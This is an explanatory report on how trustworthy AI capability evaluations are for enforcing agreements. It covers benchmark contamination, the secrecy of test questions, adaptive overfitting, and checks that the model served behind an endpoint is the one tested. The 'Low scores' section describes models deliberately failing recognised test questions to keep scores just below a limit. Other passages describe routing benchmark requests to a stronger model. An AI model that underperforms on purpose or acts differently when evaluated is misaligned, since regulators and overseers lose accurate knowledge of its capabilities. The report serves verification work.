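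These results matter for an agreement on AI that automates AI research, because researchers must choose which questions to pursue as well as write code. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) found a similar weakness when models had to pick the better of two AI safety research proposals. Claude Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers 60% of the time, while other researchers agreed with them an estimated 77% of the time. The test has only 92 pairs, so 60% is barely distinguishable from guessing.

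The judgement tasks have their own problems as measures, though. If no model produces a useful evaluation, the task cannot show which model came closest. The scores also depend on the opinions of the evaluator's staff, which a government accused of breaking an agreement could dispute much more easily than the output of a scoring program.

### Training for the tasks

Long before the November update, critics had argued that developers could raise their models' horizons without improving them much elsewhere. *How to game the METR plot*, a forum essay posted in December 2025 by a user called shash42, points out that the best models of that year had horizons of between one and four hours, a range in which METR's original set had only 14 tasks. METR had also published a short description of each task in its largest collection. Many tasks in this range were cybersecurity contests or exercises in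 training machine-learning models. A developer could commission thousands of similar exercises from a data supplier and train on them without seeing the real questions.

A small improvement in score can lengthen the horizon a lot. One commenter on the essay noted that Claude Opus 4.5 had solved about 75% of the tasks and GPT-5 about 70%, yet METR gave Claude Opus 4.5 roughly twice GPT-5's horizon. If all 170 tasks counted equally, that five-point gap would be only eight or nine tasks.

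shash42 did not accuse any company of doing this deliberately. Developers want their models to be good at programming and cybersecurity anyway, and may improve their horizons as a side effect. In that case the higher horizon reflects a real gain on those kinds of task, but overstates how much the model has improved at others. For an agreement about cyberattacks, the gain would be exactly what inspectors wanted to detect.

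METR staff replied in the comments in a personal capacity. They mostly addressed another of shash42's claims, that the exponential trend is almost guaranteed once METR assumes a logistic curve. One of them fitted a very different curve and still got exponential growth. Other commenters' checks and the later re-analyses support METR on this point. One of the researchers behind the original time-horizon paper largely agreed with the criticism that the tasks are too few and too narrow in range, and called this one of the main reasons people read too much into the measure.

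METR's March 2026 analysis partly tests whether models benefit from published material. About 15% of the tasks in Time Horizon 1.1 are public, and leaving them out changed the 50% horizon by no more than 5% to 10% for most models. The exception was Claude Opus 4.6, whose horizon dropped by 40%, as shown in the table above. Nearly all of that drop came from a handful of public machine-learning research tasks, on which it scored between 86% and 100% and its predecessor scored no more than 50%. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR's simple checks found no sign that the model had memorised the research tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 is also unusually good at this kind of optimisation problem in general, so METR considers the scores legitimate.

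This comparison can reveal training on the public tasks themselves, but not the strategy that shash42 described. If a developer trained its model on exercises similar to the private tasks, the model's scores would rise on both sets, and the gap between them might not change. A developer that wanted a shorter horizon could also use the published descriptions to choose which kinds of long task its model should fail.

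## What keeping a test secret protects against

When METR left its public tasks out of the analysis, Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon fell by 40%, and METR had to investigate whether the model had memorised those tasks. A secret test should avoid that problem if the developer never sees the questions, because it then cannot train a model on them. But evaluators call several different arrangements "private", and under the most common one the company being tested receives every question.

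### Who sees the questions

| What is secret | Example | What the developer can see |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks | Questions and answers, before training |
| Only the answers | CritPt, the physics test, as the Intelligence Index used it in September 2026 | Questions, before training |
| Questions and answers, but the test runs on the developer's servers | AA-Omniscience, the factual test in the same index | Questions, once the first test has run |
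| Questions and answers, and the test runs on hardware the developer cannot read | A secret test of a downloaded open-weight model on the evaluator's own computers | Nothing |

Running a test through an API sends every question to the developer's servers in readable form, so a developer that keeps logs has a copy. It still lacks the answer key, but it can hire experts to write one. In a comment on the forum post *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, one reader estimated from job adverts that a benchmark of several hundred very hard mathematics problems had cost between $400,000 and $2 million to create. Answering somebody else's problems probably costs a similar amount, which a leading AI company could easily afford.

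Some developers offer customers a contract under which the API stores no requests. An evaluator with such a contract must still trust the developer to honor it, because the evaluator cannot inspect the servers. Outsiders also cannot tell whether a developer has searched its logs for test questions. The search would be simple if the evaluator used an account in its own name, since all 3,000 AA-Omniscience questions would come from that account.

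Evaluators can avoid this by running the model on their own computers, but only if the developer has released the weights. For other models they would need secure hardware that hides the questions from the developer and the weights from the evaluator.

### Fresh copies of old tests

One way to measure contamination is to write new questions that closely resemble the public ones and compare scores on the two sets. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) did this for GSM8K, a public set of school word problems, in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*. They had people write about 1,200 new problems of matching difficulty, without help from AI, and called the new set GSM1k.

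Some models scored up to 8 percentage points lower on the new problems. In several model families, including Mistral's and Microsoft's Phi, models of nearly every size did worse. Models that assigned higher probability to the text of the old problems also tended to show larger drops, which suggests that they had memorised some of it. The leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google showed little or no drop. Even the worst affected models solved many of the new problems, so their ability was real, though contamination had exaggerated it.

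The GSM1k comparison could detect small effects because GSM1k and the GSM8k test set each have over a thousand questions. At scores near 80%, a gap of about 3 points between the two is unlikely to be due to chance.

A model can memorise much of a public test. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small Alibaba model, the first 60% of each problem in MATH-500, a public set of competition problems. The model completed more than half of them word for word, but none from a set published after its release.

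Both methods test whether a model has memorised particular questions, so, like METR's comparison of public and private tasks, they would not show whether it had practised on thousands of similar problems.

### SWE-bench Verified

In August 2024 OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified, which became a standard measure of programming ability in launch announcements. Each task asks a model to fix a reported fault from one of 12 open-source Python projects. The scoring software then runs tests taken from the human programmers' fix, which the model is not shown. But the faults and fixes were all on the public internet, where AI developers gather training data.

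One of the two reasons OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives for abandoning the benchmark is that many of its tests are faulty. Experienced engineers reviewed 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts, and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. Some tests required a function name that the task description never mentioned, so a correct fix that used another name would fail. The flawed tasks make up about 16% of the whole set, so a model with no inside knowledge would struggle to score above about 84%. The best score had already reached 80.9%.

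Keeping a test secret also protects against contamination. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter that the task description left out, and the model's written reasoning showed that it remembered the parameter from a later version of the software. If memory explains all 31 successes, contamination added 6.2 points to GPT-5.2's score.

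OpenAI then had GPT-5 question a version of GPT-5.2 and two competitors' models, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, about every task, varying its approach over 15 turns. One AI judge labelled how much each answer revealed, and another checked the strongest cases to make sure GPT-5 had not revealed the solution itself. Given only a task's ID, Gemini 3 Flash reproduced details of the description and the fix, including line numbers. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment from the original code word for word.

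OpenAI competes with Anthropic and Google, but the benchmark is public, so anyone can repeat the exercise. It shows that all the tested models had seen some of the tasks, but it doesn't measure how many points each of them gained. *The SWE-Bench Illusion* (Liang, Garg and Zilouchian Moghaddam, 2025) comes a little closer to measuring this. Models were given a description of a fault, but no code, and asked to name the file containing it. The best result was 76% for projects in the benchmark and 53% for projects outside it. The difference is large, but naming the file is only part of fixing a fault.

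Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, now labeled "Flawed", describes a second leak unrelated to training. Each task comes with a copy of the project, and its later history contains the human fix, so Epoch deletes that history before the model starts and blocks internet access.

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement. When it questioned models about that benchmark, it found fewer and milder cases of contamination, and no model reproduced a complete fix from memory. OpenAI also advised benchmark authors to password-protect their files and include canary strings, distinctive pieces of text that help developers find the files and remove them from training data. Canary strings help developers avoid training on a test by accident, but they don't stop a dishonest developer from doing so deliberately.

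### How a secret test wears out

Even if the answers never leak, a developer can learn about them from the scores. Suppose an evaluator publishes 200 yes-or-no questions, keeps the answers secret and returns a total score for every submission. A developer who knows nothing about the subject submits 100 sheets of random answers. By luck, some score a little above 50% and others a little below. The developer reverses every answer on the sheets that scored below 50%, then takes the majority answer to each question across all 100 sheets. The resulting sheet will score about 71%.

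With n questions and k random sheets, the expected score is approximately

Φ(√(2k / πn))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Doubling the submissions to 200 raises the expected score to about 79%. Blum and Hardt (2015) describe an attack of this type in *The Ladder*, a paper on machine-learning contests, and show that it can push the error in a leaderboard up to the order of √(k/n).

A developer can cause the same problem without meaning to, by adjusting a model, checking the score and keeping the changes that raise it. The problem arises because earlier scores influence later submissions. If the developer had chosen all k models in advance, the largest error among their scores would grow only as √(log k / n).

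Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) proposed a remedy in *The reusable holdout*. The evaluator keeps one set of questions secret and gives the developer another. Whenever the developer submits a model, the evaluator's software compares its scores on the two sets. If they are close, the software returns the score on the developer's own set, which reveals almost nothing about the secret one. If they differ by more than a slightly randomised threshold, the software returns the secret score with some random noise added. Leaving out smaller factors, the number of secret questions needed to keep every reported score within τ of the truth is proportional to

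√B × log(k) / τ²

where k is the number of submissions and B is the number of times the two scores differ noticeably. The developer can therefore make an enormous number of submissions, as long as few of them overfit.

Blum and Hardt's own remedy, the Ladder, needs only the secret set. It reports a new score only if it beats the developer's previous best by more than a fixed step, and otherwise repeats the old best. With steps of 5 points a score can rise at most 20 times, however many submissions the developer makes, so most submissions reveal very little. The error is at most of the order of

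(log(kn) / n)^(1/3)

For the 200-question test, going from 100 submissions to 10,000 multiplies √(k/n) by ten but raises the Ladder's bound by only 14%.

These guarantees are too loose for tests the size AI evaluators use. If the constant omitted from the Ladder's formula is 1, the bound on the error after 100 submissions is 37 percentage points for a 200-question test and 16 points for a 3,000-question test. Real errors should usually be much smaller than these worst-case bounds, but a monitoring body could not cite the theorem to show that a score is accurate to within a few points.

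In practice, overfitting to scores seems to happen fairly slowly. Roelofs, Shankar and colleagues studied more than a hundred contests on the website Kaggle in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (2019). Contestants see their scores on one part of the test data as they work, and the organisers use another part to decide the final ranking. The two sets of scores mostly agreed, despite many repeated submissions.

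A developer that cannot see the questions is even more restricted, because it can only choose among whole models. On a 200-question test where models score about 50%, the highest-scoring of 100 equally good versions would be overrated by at most about 9 percentage points on average, and by less if the versions tended to fail the same questions. A developer gets far fewer than 100 tries if the evaluator tests each released model only once. However, if the evaluator runs the test through the developer's API, a developer that keeps its logs can find the questions there and combine them with the scores, as in the yes-or-no example.

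### FrontierMath

The FrontierMath test was kept secret, but one of the companies it measures had access to it. *FrontierMath* (Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson, 2024) introduced the test in November 2024 as a set of unpublished problems written by more than 60 mathematicians. No leading model could solve more than 2% of them. The mathematicians signed confidentiality agreements, and Epoch told them not to email about the problems or work on them in online editors.

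On 20 December 2024 OpenAI announced its o3 model and reported that it had solved about 25% of the FrontierMath problems. The same day, a new version of the FrontierMath paper acknowledged OpenAI's support, which the four earlier versions had not mentioned. According to a January 2025 forum post about the funding, many of the mathematicians had not known about OpenAI's involvement, and most people had understood the questions to be fully private.

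Epoch AI then published the terms in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*. Epoch said OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems, owned them, and had access to the problems and solutions. Epoch could test any company's models and publish the results, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else. It had also needed permission to reveal OpenAI's involvement, and received it only shortly before the o3 announcement. The agreement allowed Epoch to tell the mathematicians that an AI company was sponsoring the work, but Epoch acknowledged that it had not done so systematically.

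Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch apologised in the comments on the forum post and said that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the material. Commenters replied that a verbal promise was hard to enforce, and one of the contributing mathematicians asked how anybody could check even a written one. They also pointed out that the promise left room for other uses. Without training on any of the problems, OpenAI could score experimental models on them as often as it liked and continue with the designs that did best, which would be adaptive overfitting with no limit on submissions.

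As the main safeguard, Epoch planned a holdout of 50 randomly chosen problems for which OpenAI would receive the questions but not the solutions. The holdout was not ready when OpenAI announced o3's score of 25%. In January 2025 Elliot Glazer, Epoch's lead mathematician, wrote that Epoch was still developing it and had not verified the score, although he personally believed the score was legitimate. In April Epoch tested the version of o3 that OpenAI had released and measured about 10%. The two tests used different versions of the model, different computing budgets and different selections of problems, so the drop is not evidence that OpenAI trained on FrontierMath.

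Later arrangements gave Epoch somewhat more control. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that OpenAI by then had all 290 private problems in Tiers 1 to 3, the original set, and the solutions to 237 of them. In Tier 4, a harder extension, OpenAI had 28 of the 48 private problems with their solutions, and Epoch withheld the other 20 and their solutions. Withholding the problems as well as the solutions is safer because OpenAI then cannot work out the solutions in advance, unless it takes the problems from its API logs.

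Epoch AI has also started to use problems that nobody has solved, so there is no answer key. It charges companies for access to the programs that check solutions but commits to offering everyone the same access, according to the Open Problems page of its *FrontierMath*. For *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom selected 68 conjectures that were open in August 2026 and asked models to prove or disprove them in Lean, a language in which a computer checks each step. With a budget of $300 per problem, GPT-6 Astra resolved 3% of them and four other systems resolved none.

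A test of open problems can still be contaminated. Adamczewski and Bloom note that much of a solution may already exist in published work, and it can be hard to tell whether a model has reproduced it or built on it. Each problem also becomes unusable once somebody publishes a solution.

### What a 50-problem holdout can detect

Suppose a model solves about half of FrontierMath, and Epoch wants to know whether access to the solutions helped. It compares the score on 50 held-out problems with the score on 250 accessible ones. If the two sets are equally difficult, the standard error of the difference is

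√(0.5 × 0.5 × (1/50 + 1/250)) = 0.077

or about 7.7 percentage points. The usual 95% standard requires a gap of 1.96 standard errors, which is about 15 points. Even a true gap of 15 points would pass that standard only half the time, and the true gap would have to be about 22 points for an 80% chance of detection. Adding held-out problems helps only up to a point. With an unlimited holdout, the 250 accessible problems would still leave enough uncertainty to hide a gap of 6 points.

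GPT-5.4 Pro's results show how little such a comparison can settle. In Tiers 1 to 3, it solved 52% of the problems whose solutions OpenAI had and 42% of the held-out ones. Contamination might produce that 10-point gap, but the 95% interval runs from about −5 to +25 points. In Tier 4, it did worse on the problems whose solutions OpenAI had, solving 25% of them and 55% of the held-out ones. Epoch found neither gap statistically significant. For Tier 4, an exact test shows that chance alone would produce a difference at least as unlikely about 7% of the time.

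Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports an earlier result in which GPT-5 Pro solved eight Tier 4 problems in at least one of two runs. Five of the eight were held out from OpenAI. Epoch would expect three or four if OpenAI's access to the rest of Tier 4 made no difference and the two groups were equally hard. That access therefore does not appear to have inflated OpenAI's Tier 4 scores, but an advantage of 10 or even 20 points remains possible in Tiers 1 to 3.

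Comparing OpenAI's models with other companies' models would be more informative. If the held-out problems happen to be harder, Claude and Gemini should also do worse on them, even though neither Anthropic nor Google has the solutions. If only OpenAI's models did worse, OpenAI's access would be the more likely explanation. This comparison removes much of the error from the particular problems in each set, and it doesn't require new problems.

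### The Intelligence Index becomes more private

Artificial Analysis has steadily given secret tests more weight in its Intelligence Index. In version 4.2, released on 4 September 2026, tests with private questions or answers made up 40% of the index, which Artificial Analysis described as double the figure for version 4.1. The share rose to 45% in version 4.3, which added a private set of office workflows, and to 60% in version 5, released on 27 October. The weights have not changed since.

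The private 60% of the index consists of AA-Briefcase, AA-Omniscience, FrontierCode, AutomationBench-AA and the hard subset of CritPt. The other 40% is public. If contamination raised a model's score by 10 points on every public test, the model would gain 4 points on the index, more than the 3-point gap between first and third place when version 5 came out. Under version 4.1, the model would have gained 8 points from the same contamination.

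Organisations other than Artificial Analysis also hold some of these private questions. Cognition, which sells a coding agent, created FrontierCode, and the software company Zapier created the office workflows. Each additional organisation with a copy could leak the questions. Testing closed models through their APIs also sends most of the private questions to the models' developers. The 60% is the share that a developer could not have downloaded before the first test, and the share that no developer has ever received is certainly much smaller.

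A recent revision of AA-Omniscience gives a hint of whether its public questions had inflated scores. The first version had 6,000 questions, 600 of them public. For version 1.1, Artificial Analysis removed those 600 along with questions that had become too easy, added new ones and corrected others. Models' net scores fell by 2 points on average, and the median fall was only 0.6. Removing easy questions should lower scores anyway, so there is no sign of widespread inflation. But this is a weak test, because only a tenth of the old questions were public, and even a large advantage on them would have raised a model's total score by just a few points.

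### Errors that outsiders cannot find

Outsiders cannot check a secret test for mistakes. When Epoch announced FrontierMath, Besiroglu and colleagues reported that second reviews of a random sample had found errors in about 1 problem in 20. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* carried a notice that a new AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The corrected version came out in June. According to *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, 42% of the problems had contained errors. Epoch corrected 135 of them and removed another 12.

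For a year and a half, companies and journalists quoted scores from a test with far more mistakes than its creators believed. Mathematicians outside the project could do little to find those mistakes, because Epoch had published only 12 of the 350 problems.

Errors in a test's answer keys usually make models look weaker than they are. If a third of the keys were wrong, a model that solved every problem would score only about 67%, so no model could exceed a treaty limit of 70% on that test. On the same assumption, GPT-5.4 Pro's score of 50% in Tiers 1 to 3 would mean that it had solved about 75% of the problems with correct answer keys.

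Errors in an answer key can help reveal contamination. Besiroglu and colleagues designed FrontierMath's answers, which are large numbers or complicated mathematical objects, to have less than a 1% chance of being guessed correctly. A model that gives the same wrong answer as a faulty key has therefore either made the same mistake as the problem's author or seen the key. Epoch could look for such matches in its old records. Even a few, on problems where the author made an unusual mistake, would be stronger evidence of contamination than a 10-point gap in scores.

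Mistakes in a published test can still take a long time to find. OpenAI audited SWE-bench Verified 18 months after its release, and Epoch had earlier estimated the benchmark's error rate at only 5% to 10%. But anyone who doubted a score could look at the tasks behind it. A government accused of exceeding a treaty limit would want to do the same, and a monitoring body that showed it the questions would then have to replace them.

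First Proof (2026), a project that tests AI systems on research mathematics, uses each set of problems only once. Between 2 and 5 October it gave five systems ten new problems, and thirty experts then graded the solutions without knowing which system had written them. On 14 October it published the problems, solutions, referee reports and system logs. Outsiders can check everything, and a leak after that date does no harm because the problems are not reused. But with only ten problems, a system that solves seven has a standard error of about 14 percentage points, and a new set may be harder or easier than the last.

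An easier compromise is to publish a random sample of a large secret test. If reviewers found 5 faulty questions in a sample of 100, the error rate for the whole test would probably be between 2% and 11%, which would have been enough to reveal FrontierMath's problems. This only works if the sample is random. Artificial Analysis releases a public subset of AA-Omniscience, but it adjusted the subset to make models' results match those on the private questions, which makes it less suitable for estimating errors.

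### Low scores

These precautions do much less against a developer that wants a low score, because its model can deliberately fail even questions it has never seen. Secrecy makes this slightly harder. If a test is public, a developer can have its model recognise the exact questions and fail only those, without customers noticing. If the questions are new, the model has to recognise a test from its general style or from the account that sends it, and may sometimes fail a paying customer by mistake. This protection lasts for only one run through the API, because a developer that keeps logs can then match the questions exactly. A monitoring body concerned about understated capability would therefore need new questions for every test.

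The organization running the test should also limit what it tells the developer. A developer that learns its model's exact score can adjust the number of deliberate failures until the score is just below the limit. If it learns only whether the score was below the limit, it may make the model fail more questions than necessary, which makes the failures easier to spot.

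## Whether the model tested is the model in use

An evaluator that tests a model through an API reports the score under the model's name, but the developer decides which system handles requests sent to that name. Customers may be using a different system from the one the evaluator tested, and both systems may change later.

### What can differ behind an endpoint

*Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (Ristea and Mavroudis, 2026) points out that providers often change the system behind a model name without changing the name. In April 2025 an update made OpenAI's GPT-4o unusually agreeable. OpenAI withdrew the update within four days, and the model kept its name throughout. Researchers who had tested GPT-4o a few days earlier could not tell whether their results still applied.

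| What differs | Ordinary reason | Effect on a capability test |
|---|---|---|
| Other weights | The developer has updated the model | Can raise or lower the score |
| Compressed weights, with less numerical precision | They cost less to run | Usually a small loss |
| Hidden instructions | They set the tone or safety rules | Can change the style, or make the model fail chosen tasks |
| Reasoning budget or answer length | Shorter answers save money | Can lower the score a lot |
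| Routing between models | It spreads the load | The score is an average over several models |
| Filters | They block dangerous requests | Can hide abilities that the developer's own staff can still use |

All of these changes can be innocent, and a tester cannot infer the motive from the answers. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) cites a study that ran one reasoning model on five inference engines, the programs that execute a model, with the same weights, prompts, precision and hardware. Scores on the GSM8K word problems still varied by 16.6 percentage points. *The Silent Hyperparameter* (2026) found that the choice of engine often changed accuracy by several points but rarely changed the models' ranking. A five-point difference between two endpoints is therefore not, by itself, evidence of cheating.

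Some faults affect only some requests. In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) recall that bugs in Anthropic's infrastructure in 2025 degraded up to 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 and went unnoticed for weeks. If 16% of answers were right 40% of the time and the rest were right 60% of the time, an evaluator would have measured about 57% accuracy, which doesn't look suspicious.

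### Three kinds of access

Before a launch, a developer may give an evaluator a private endpoint. A high score there shows that the developer has a system that can do the tasks, but not that the public will get that system. The tested and released models can be very different, as they were with Meta's customised Llama 4 Maverick. A low score shows even less, because the developer may have a stronger model that it chose not to connect.

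A test of the public endpoint measures what customers can use that day. The evaluator can open an account without the developer's help, but cannot test models that the developer uses only internally or turn off the endpoint's filters.

An evaluator that has the weights can run the model on its own computers, so it knows which file it tested, can choose the settings, and can repeat the test years later. But it still does not know whether the developer's service runs the same file.

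An evaluator with private access before launch can save the model's answers and compare them with the public model's answers afterwards. Relying on the developer's labels would be easier, and Ristea and Mavroudis tested one such label, the "system fingerprint", a code OpenAI's older API can return that is meant to identify the configuration that answered. Between March and May 2026, they collected 11,600 codes for each of six model names, always sending the same prompt with the same settings. The number of different codes per name ranged from 37, for a dated version of GPT-4o that users expect to stay fixed, to 223. They conclude that the codes cannot tie a test result to one fixed system. OpenAI has since marked the field as deprecated.

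### The mystery shopper policy

Artificial Analysis checks private endpoints against public ones. Co-founder Micah Hill-Smith said in a Latent Space podcast interview, *Artificial Analysis* (2026), that it was "totally possible" for a laboratory to put a different model behind a private endpoint. The company therefore registers accounts that aren't on its own domain and uses them to run its intelligence and speed tests, so the laboratory can't identify it. It tells every laboratory it works with about this practice, which it calls its mystery shopper policy. Hill-Smith said that none had objected, because each wants to believe that its competitors can't manipulate the results either.

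Telling developers about the anonymous accounts in advance probably makes the policy more effective. If they know the accounts exist but not which ones they are, their only safe course is to treat all customers alike.

The policy should catch a developer that gives the evaluator's private endpoint a larger reasoning budget than customers get. If the model scored 60% there and 50% through an ordinary account, the evaluator would know that the two setups differed. The policy should also catch a developer that gives special treatment to accounts registered to Artificial Analysis.

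A developer that kept the questions from the first run could recognize them in the second and send those requests to the stronger model, no matter who made them. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) call this benchmark evasion in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*. New questions in the anonymous run would prevent exact matching, but a new account that sends thousands of exam questions in an afternoon could still look suspicious. Ristea and Mavroudis recommend making test requests resemble normal traffic and varying the accounts, locations and patterns of use.

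The policy also cannot detect a change to the whole public service, because the private and anonymous runs would then agree. This hardly matters if the developer wants a high score, since customers also get the better model. The developer might cut the reasoning budget after launch week, but a later anonymous test could reveal that. The limitation matters much more if the developer wants a low score. The developer could sell everyone a weakened model and keep the full one for its own staff, and anonymous tests would confirm the low score. The policy is therefore better suited to informing buyers than to enforcing a limit on what a developer may build.

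### How many questions a comparison needs

Suppose a model's true accuracy is 55% on the private endpoint and 50% on the public one. With 200 questions on each side, the standard error of the difference is 5 points, so the evaluator would probably miss the gap. For an 80% chance of detecting it, with a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is no gap, the number of questions needed on each side is

n = (1.96 × √(2m(1 − m)) + 0.842 × √(p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)))² / (p − q)²

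where p and q are the two accuracies and m is their average. With p = 0.50, q = 0.55 and m = 0.525, this gives about 1,570 questions on each side. A ten-point gap needs only about 390, while a gap of 2.5 points needs about 6,270.

Asking both endpoints the same questions reduces the number needed, because differences in difficulty cancel out. If the two runs disagreed on 20% of the questions, about 630 questions would be enough to detect the five-point gap. But reusing questions also lets a developer recognise the second run.

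An evaluator with a large secret test could avoid this problem by randomly splitting the questions between the two accounts. Sending 1,500 of AA-Omniscience's 3,000 questions through each account would give it about a 78% chance of detecting the five-point gap, and the developer would not see any question twice. Most of the other tests in the Intelligence Index are far too small for this.

### Comparing the answers themselves

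Marking an answer right or wrong discards most of the information in it. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, compare the text instead, which takes fewer requests and needs no answer key. They send the same 25 prompts to an endpoint and to a trusted copy of the model, and collect an average of ten answers per prompt from each. Software then takes pairs of answers to the same prompt and counts the positions where both have the same character. It calculates

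D = S(reference, reference) + S(endpoint, endpoint) − 2 × S(reference, endpoint)

where S is the average number of matches for that kind of pair. If the same system wrote all the answers, the three averages will be about equal and D will be close to zero. If two reference answers match in 30 places on average, two endpoint answers in 34, and one of each in 27, then D is 30 + 34 − 54 = 10. To see whether chance could produce a value that large, the software can shuffle the answers into two random groups many times and recalculate D.

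Gao and colleagues used this test on 31 commercial endpoints in the summer of 2024. Nine companies ran the endpoints, which offered four of Meta's Llama models. Eleven endpoints gave significantly different answers from the weights Meta had published. The test had a false-alarm rate of about 1%, so chance would explain less than one of these. Each audit cost under a dollar. (Liang co-founded Together AI, whose endpoints all passed, but the researchers did not share the work with any of the providers before publishing it.)

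Some of the eleven were as far from the reference as a completely different model would be. But D is only a rough guide to capability. Gao and colleagues found that it explained about 39% of the variation in accuracy differences on a programming test.

Cai and colleagues showed how a dishonest provider could defeat the test. When they replaced 20% of a large model's answers with answers from a compressed copy, the test did no better than chance. The test usually missed compressed versions of smaller models even when they supplied every answer. The researchers also trained software to tell compressed models from the originals by their writing, but it was right about half the time, no better than guessing.

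Failing to detect that a model has been compressed often matters little when measuring capability. Llama-3-70B scored 78.2% on MMLU at full precision and 77.8% after compression. But the 8-billion-parameter version fell from 20% to 15% on a mathematics test after compression.

Newer tests are cheaper and better at detecting complete swaps. In *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026) ask a model to choose from a short list of options, such as numbers, letters or colours. Models choose some options more often than others, and the pattern differs from one model to another. Collecting 50 answers to each of five prompts cost between 0.3 and 4.8 cents for the four models whose costs they analysed. For those models, the test gave the right verdict more than 99.5% of the time, averaged over one honest endpoint and 15 substitutes. The honest endpoint counts for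 only a sixteenth of that average, and the test's threshold allows it to flag about 5% of honest endpoints by mistake.

The test's weakness is that it also flags harmless changes. When Miao and colleagues made small changes without replacing the model, such as adding a neutral instruction, the test often flagged models from OpenAI, Z.ai and DeepSeek. Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed at least 69% of the time. *KBF* (2026) cites a study in which 10 of 34 pairs of providers serving the same model differed more than two different models did. A failed test is therefore a reason to investigate, but only weak evidence that the model was swapped.

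The test is also a weak check on the reasoning budget. Miao and colleagues turned reasoning off or set it as low as possible, so a provider could pass the test and still cut the model's reasoning short at high effort. Effort alone can change a score by 23 points, as the Intelligence Index results for Claude Opus 5.5 showed.

Sellers seem to substitute other models where they profit from it and buyers can't easily check. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested 24 endpoints from three unofficial resellers, and 11 failed an identity check. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 84% on a medical exam through Google's API and about 37% through the resellers. An evaluator can avoid this by buying access directly from the developer.

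All these identity tests need a trusted reference, which for a closed model is usually the developer's own API. Relying on that API removes the protection if the developer is under suspicion.

### Watching one endpoint over time

Without a trusted reference, an evaluator can still compare an endpoint's outputs with its earlier ones. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, sent the letter "x" to 189 endpoints every hour, for more than four months in all. They recorded the probabilities each model gave to possible next tokens. In laboratory trials, this method could detect a single step of extra training. On the live endpoints, it found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open-weight models. Two of the providers they contacted replied but would not give details.

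None of the 37 was at OpenAI, where they watched 19 endpoints. One of those endpoints was the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, for which Ristea and Mavroudis later recorded 129 different system codes. The two studies covered different months, but together they suggest that OpenAI's codes change much more often than the model's behaviour does.

Only 23% of the endpoints that Chauvin and colleagues could reach returned token probabilities. Their 2026 method needs only the model's text output. The method looks for prompts where the two likeliest next tokens are almost tied, so the model sometimes gives one and sometimes the other. Even a tiny change to the model tends to break the tie, and the model then gives the same answer every time. In 23 days of daily checks on 53 endpoints, they found eight lasting changes. Together AI's public changelog confirmed one of them, in which the company had redirected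 requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a newer model twice the size.

Hourly checks with this method would cost about 50 cents per endpoint a year. An evaluator could use them to decide when to repeat its full test, though they would not show whether a change had made the model stronger or weaker. They also cannot show that the endpoint was genuine when monitoring began. A provider that knows the prompts could tune a new model to answer them as the old one did, so the evaluator would have to keep the prompts secret and change them regularly.

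### The Endpoint Accuracy Index

Identity tests can show that two systems differ, but not how much the difference matters. Artificial Analysis (2026) launched its Endpoint Accuracy Index on 4 August to measure the effect on accuracy. The company runs the official weights of an open model on hardware it controls, with the developer's recommended settings, and publishes the commands so that others can repeat the setup. It then gives this reference copy and each commercial endpoint the same three tests, which cover using software tools, answering hard academic questions and reasoning over long documents. The index is the average of the endpoint's three scores, each as a percentage of the reference copy's score.

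The first results covered three models:

- For OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, some endpoints scored 22% on the tool test, compared with 37% for the reference. Providers differed in how they read and formatted the model's requests to use tools.
- For GLM-5.2, strict limits on answer length cut the model off before it had finished reasoning. The strictest endpoints scored half the reference or less on the academic questions.
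- For DeepSeek V4 Pro, most endpoints matched the reference, and DeepSeek's own scored slightly above it.

Averaging can hide a serious fault. An endpoint that scored 22% on the tool test but matched the reference on the other two would still get an index of about 86%. Buying from a more expensive provider is no safeguard, because *You Cannot Pick a Provider From the Price List* (2026) found that price did not predict accuracy among providers of the same model.

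The GLM-5.2 result matters most for a capability limit, because a developer could halve its model's score by capping the length of its answers, without changing the weights, and explain the cap as a way to save money. Evaluators can look for this by checking how much text the model generates. The lowest-scoring endpoints for GLM-5.2 and gpt-oss-120b produced about half as many tokens as the reference.

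The number of answers limits how small a difference the index can detect. At launch, the long-document test had 25 questions, each asked ten times, for 250 answers per endpoint. If those answers varied like independent coin tosses, the test would reliably detect only gaps of at least 12 or 13 points. Artificial Analysis' *Endpoint Accuracy Index v1.1 Methodology* raises the repeats to 25, which lowers that minimum to about 8 points. The test can probably detect smaller gaps than these estimates suggest, because models give consistently right or wrong answers to many questions.

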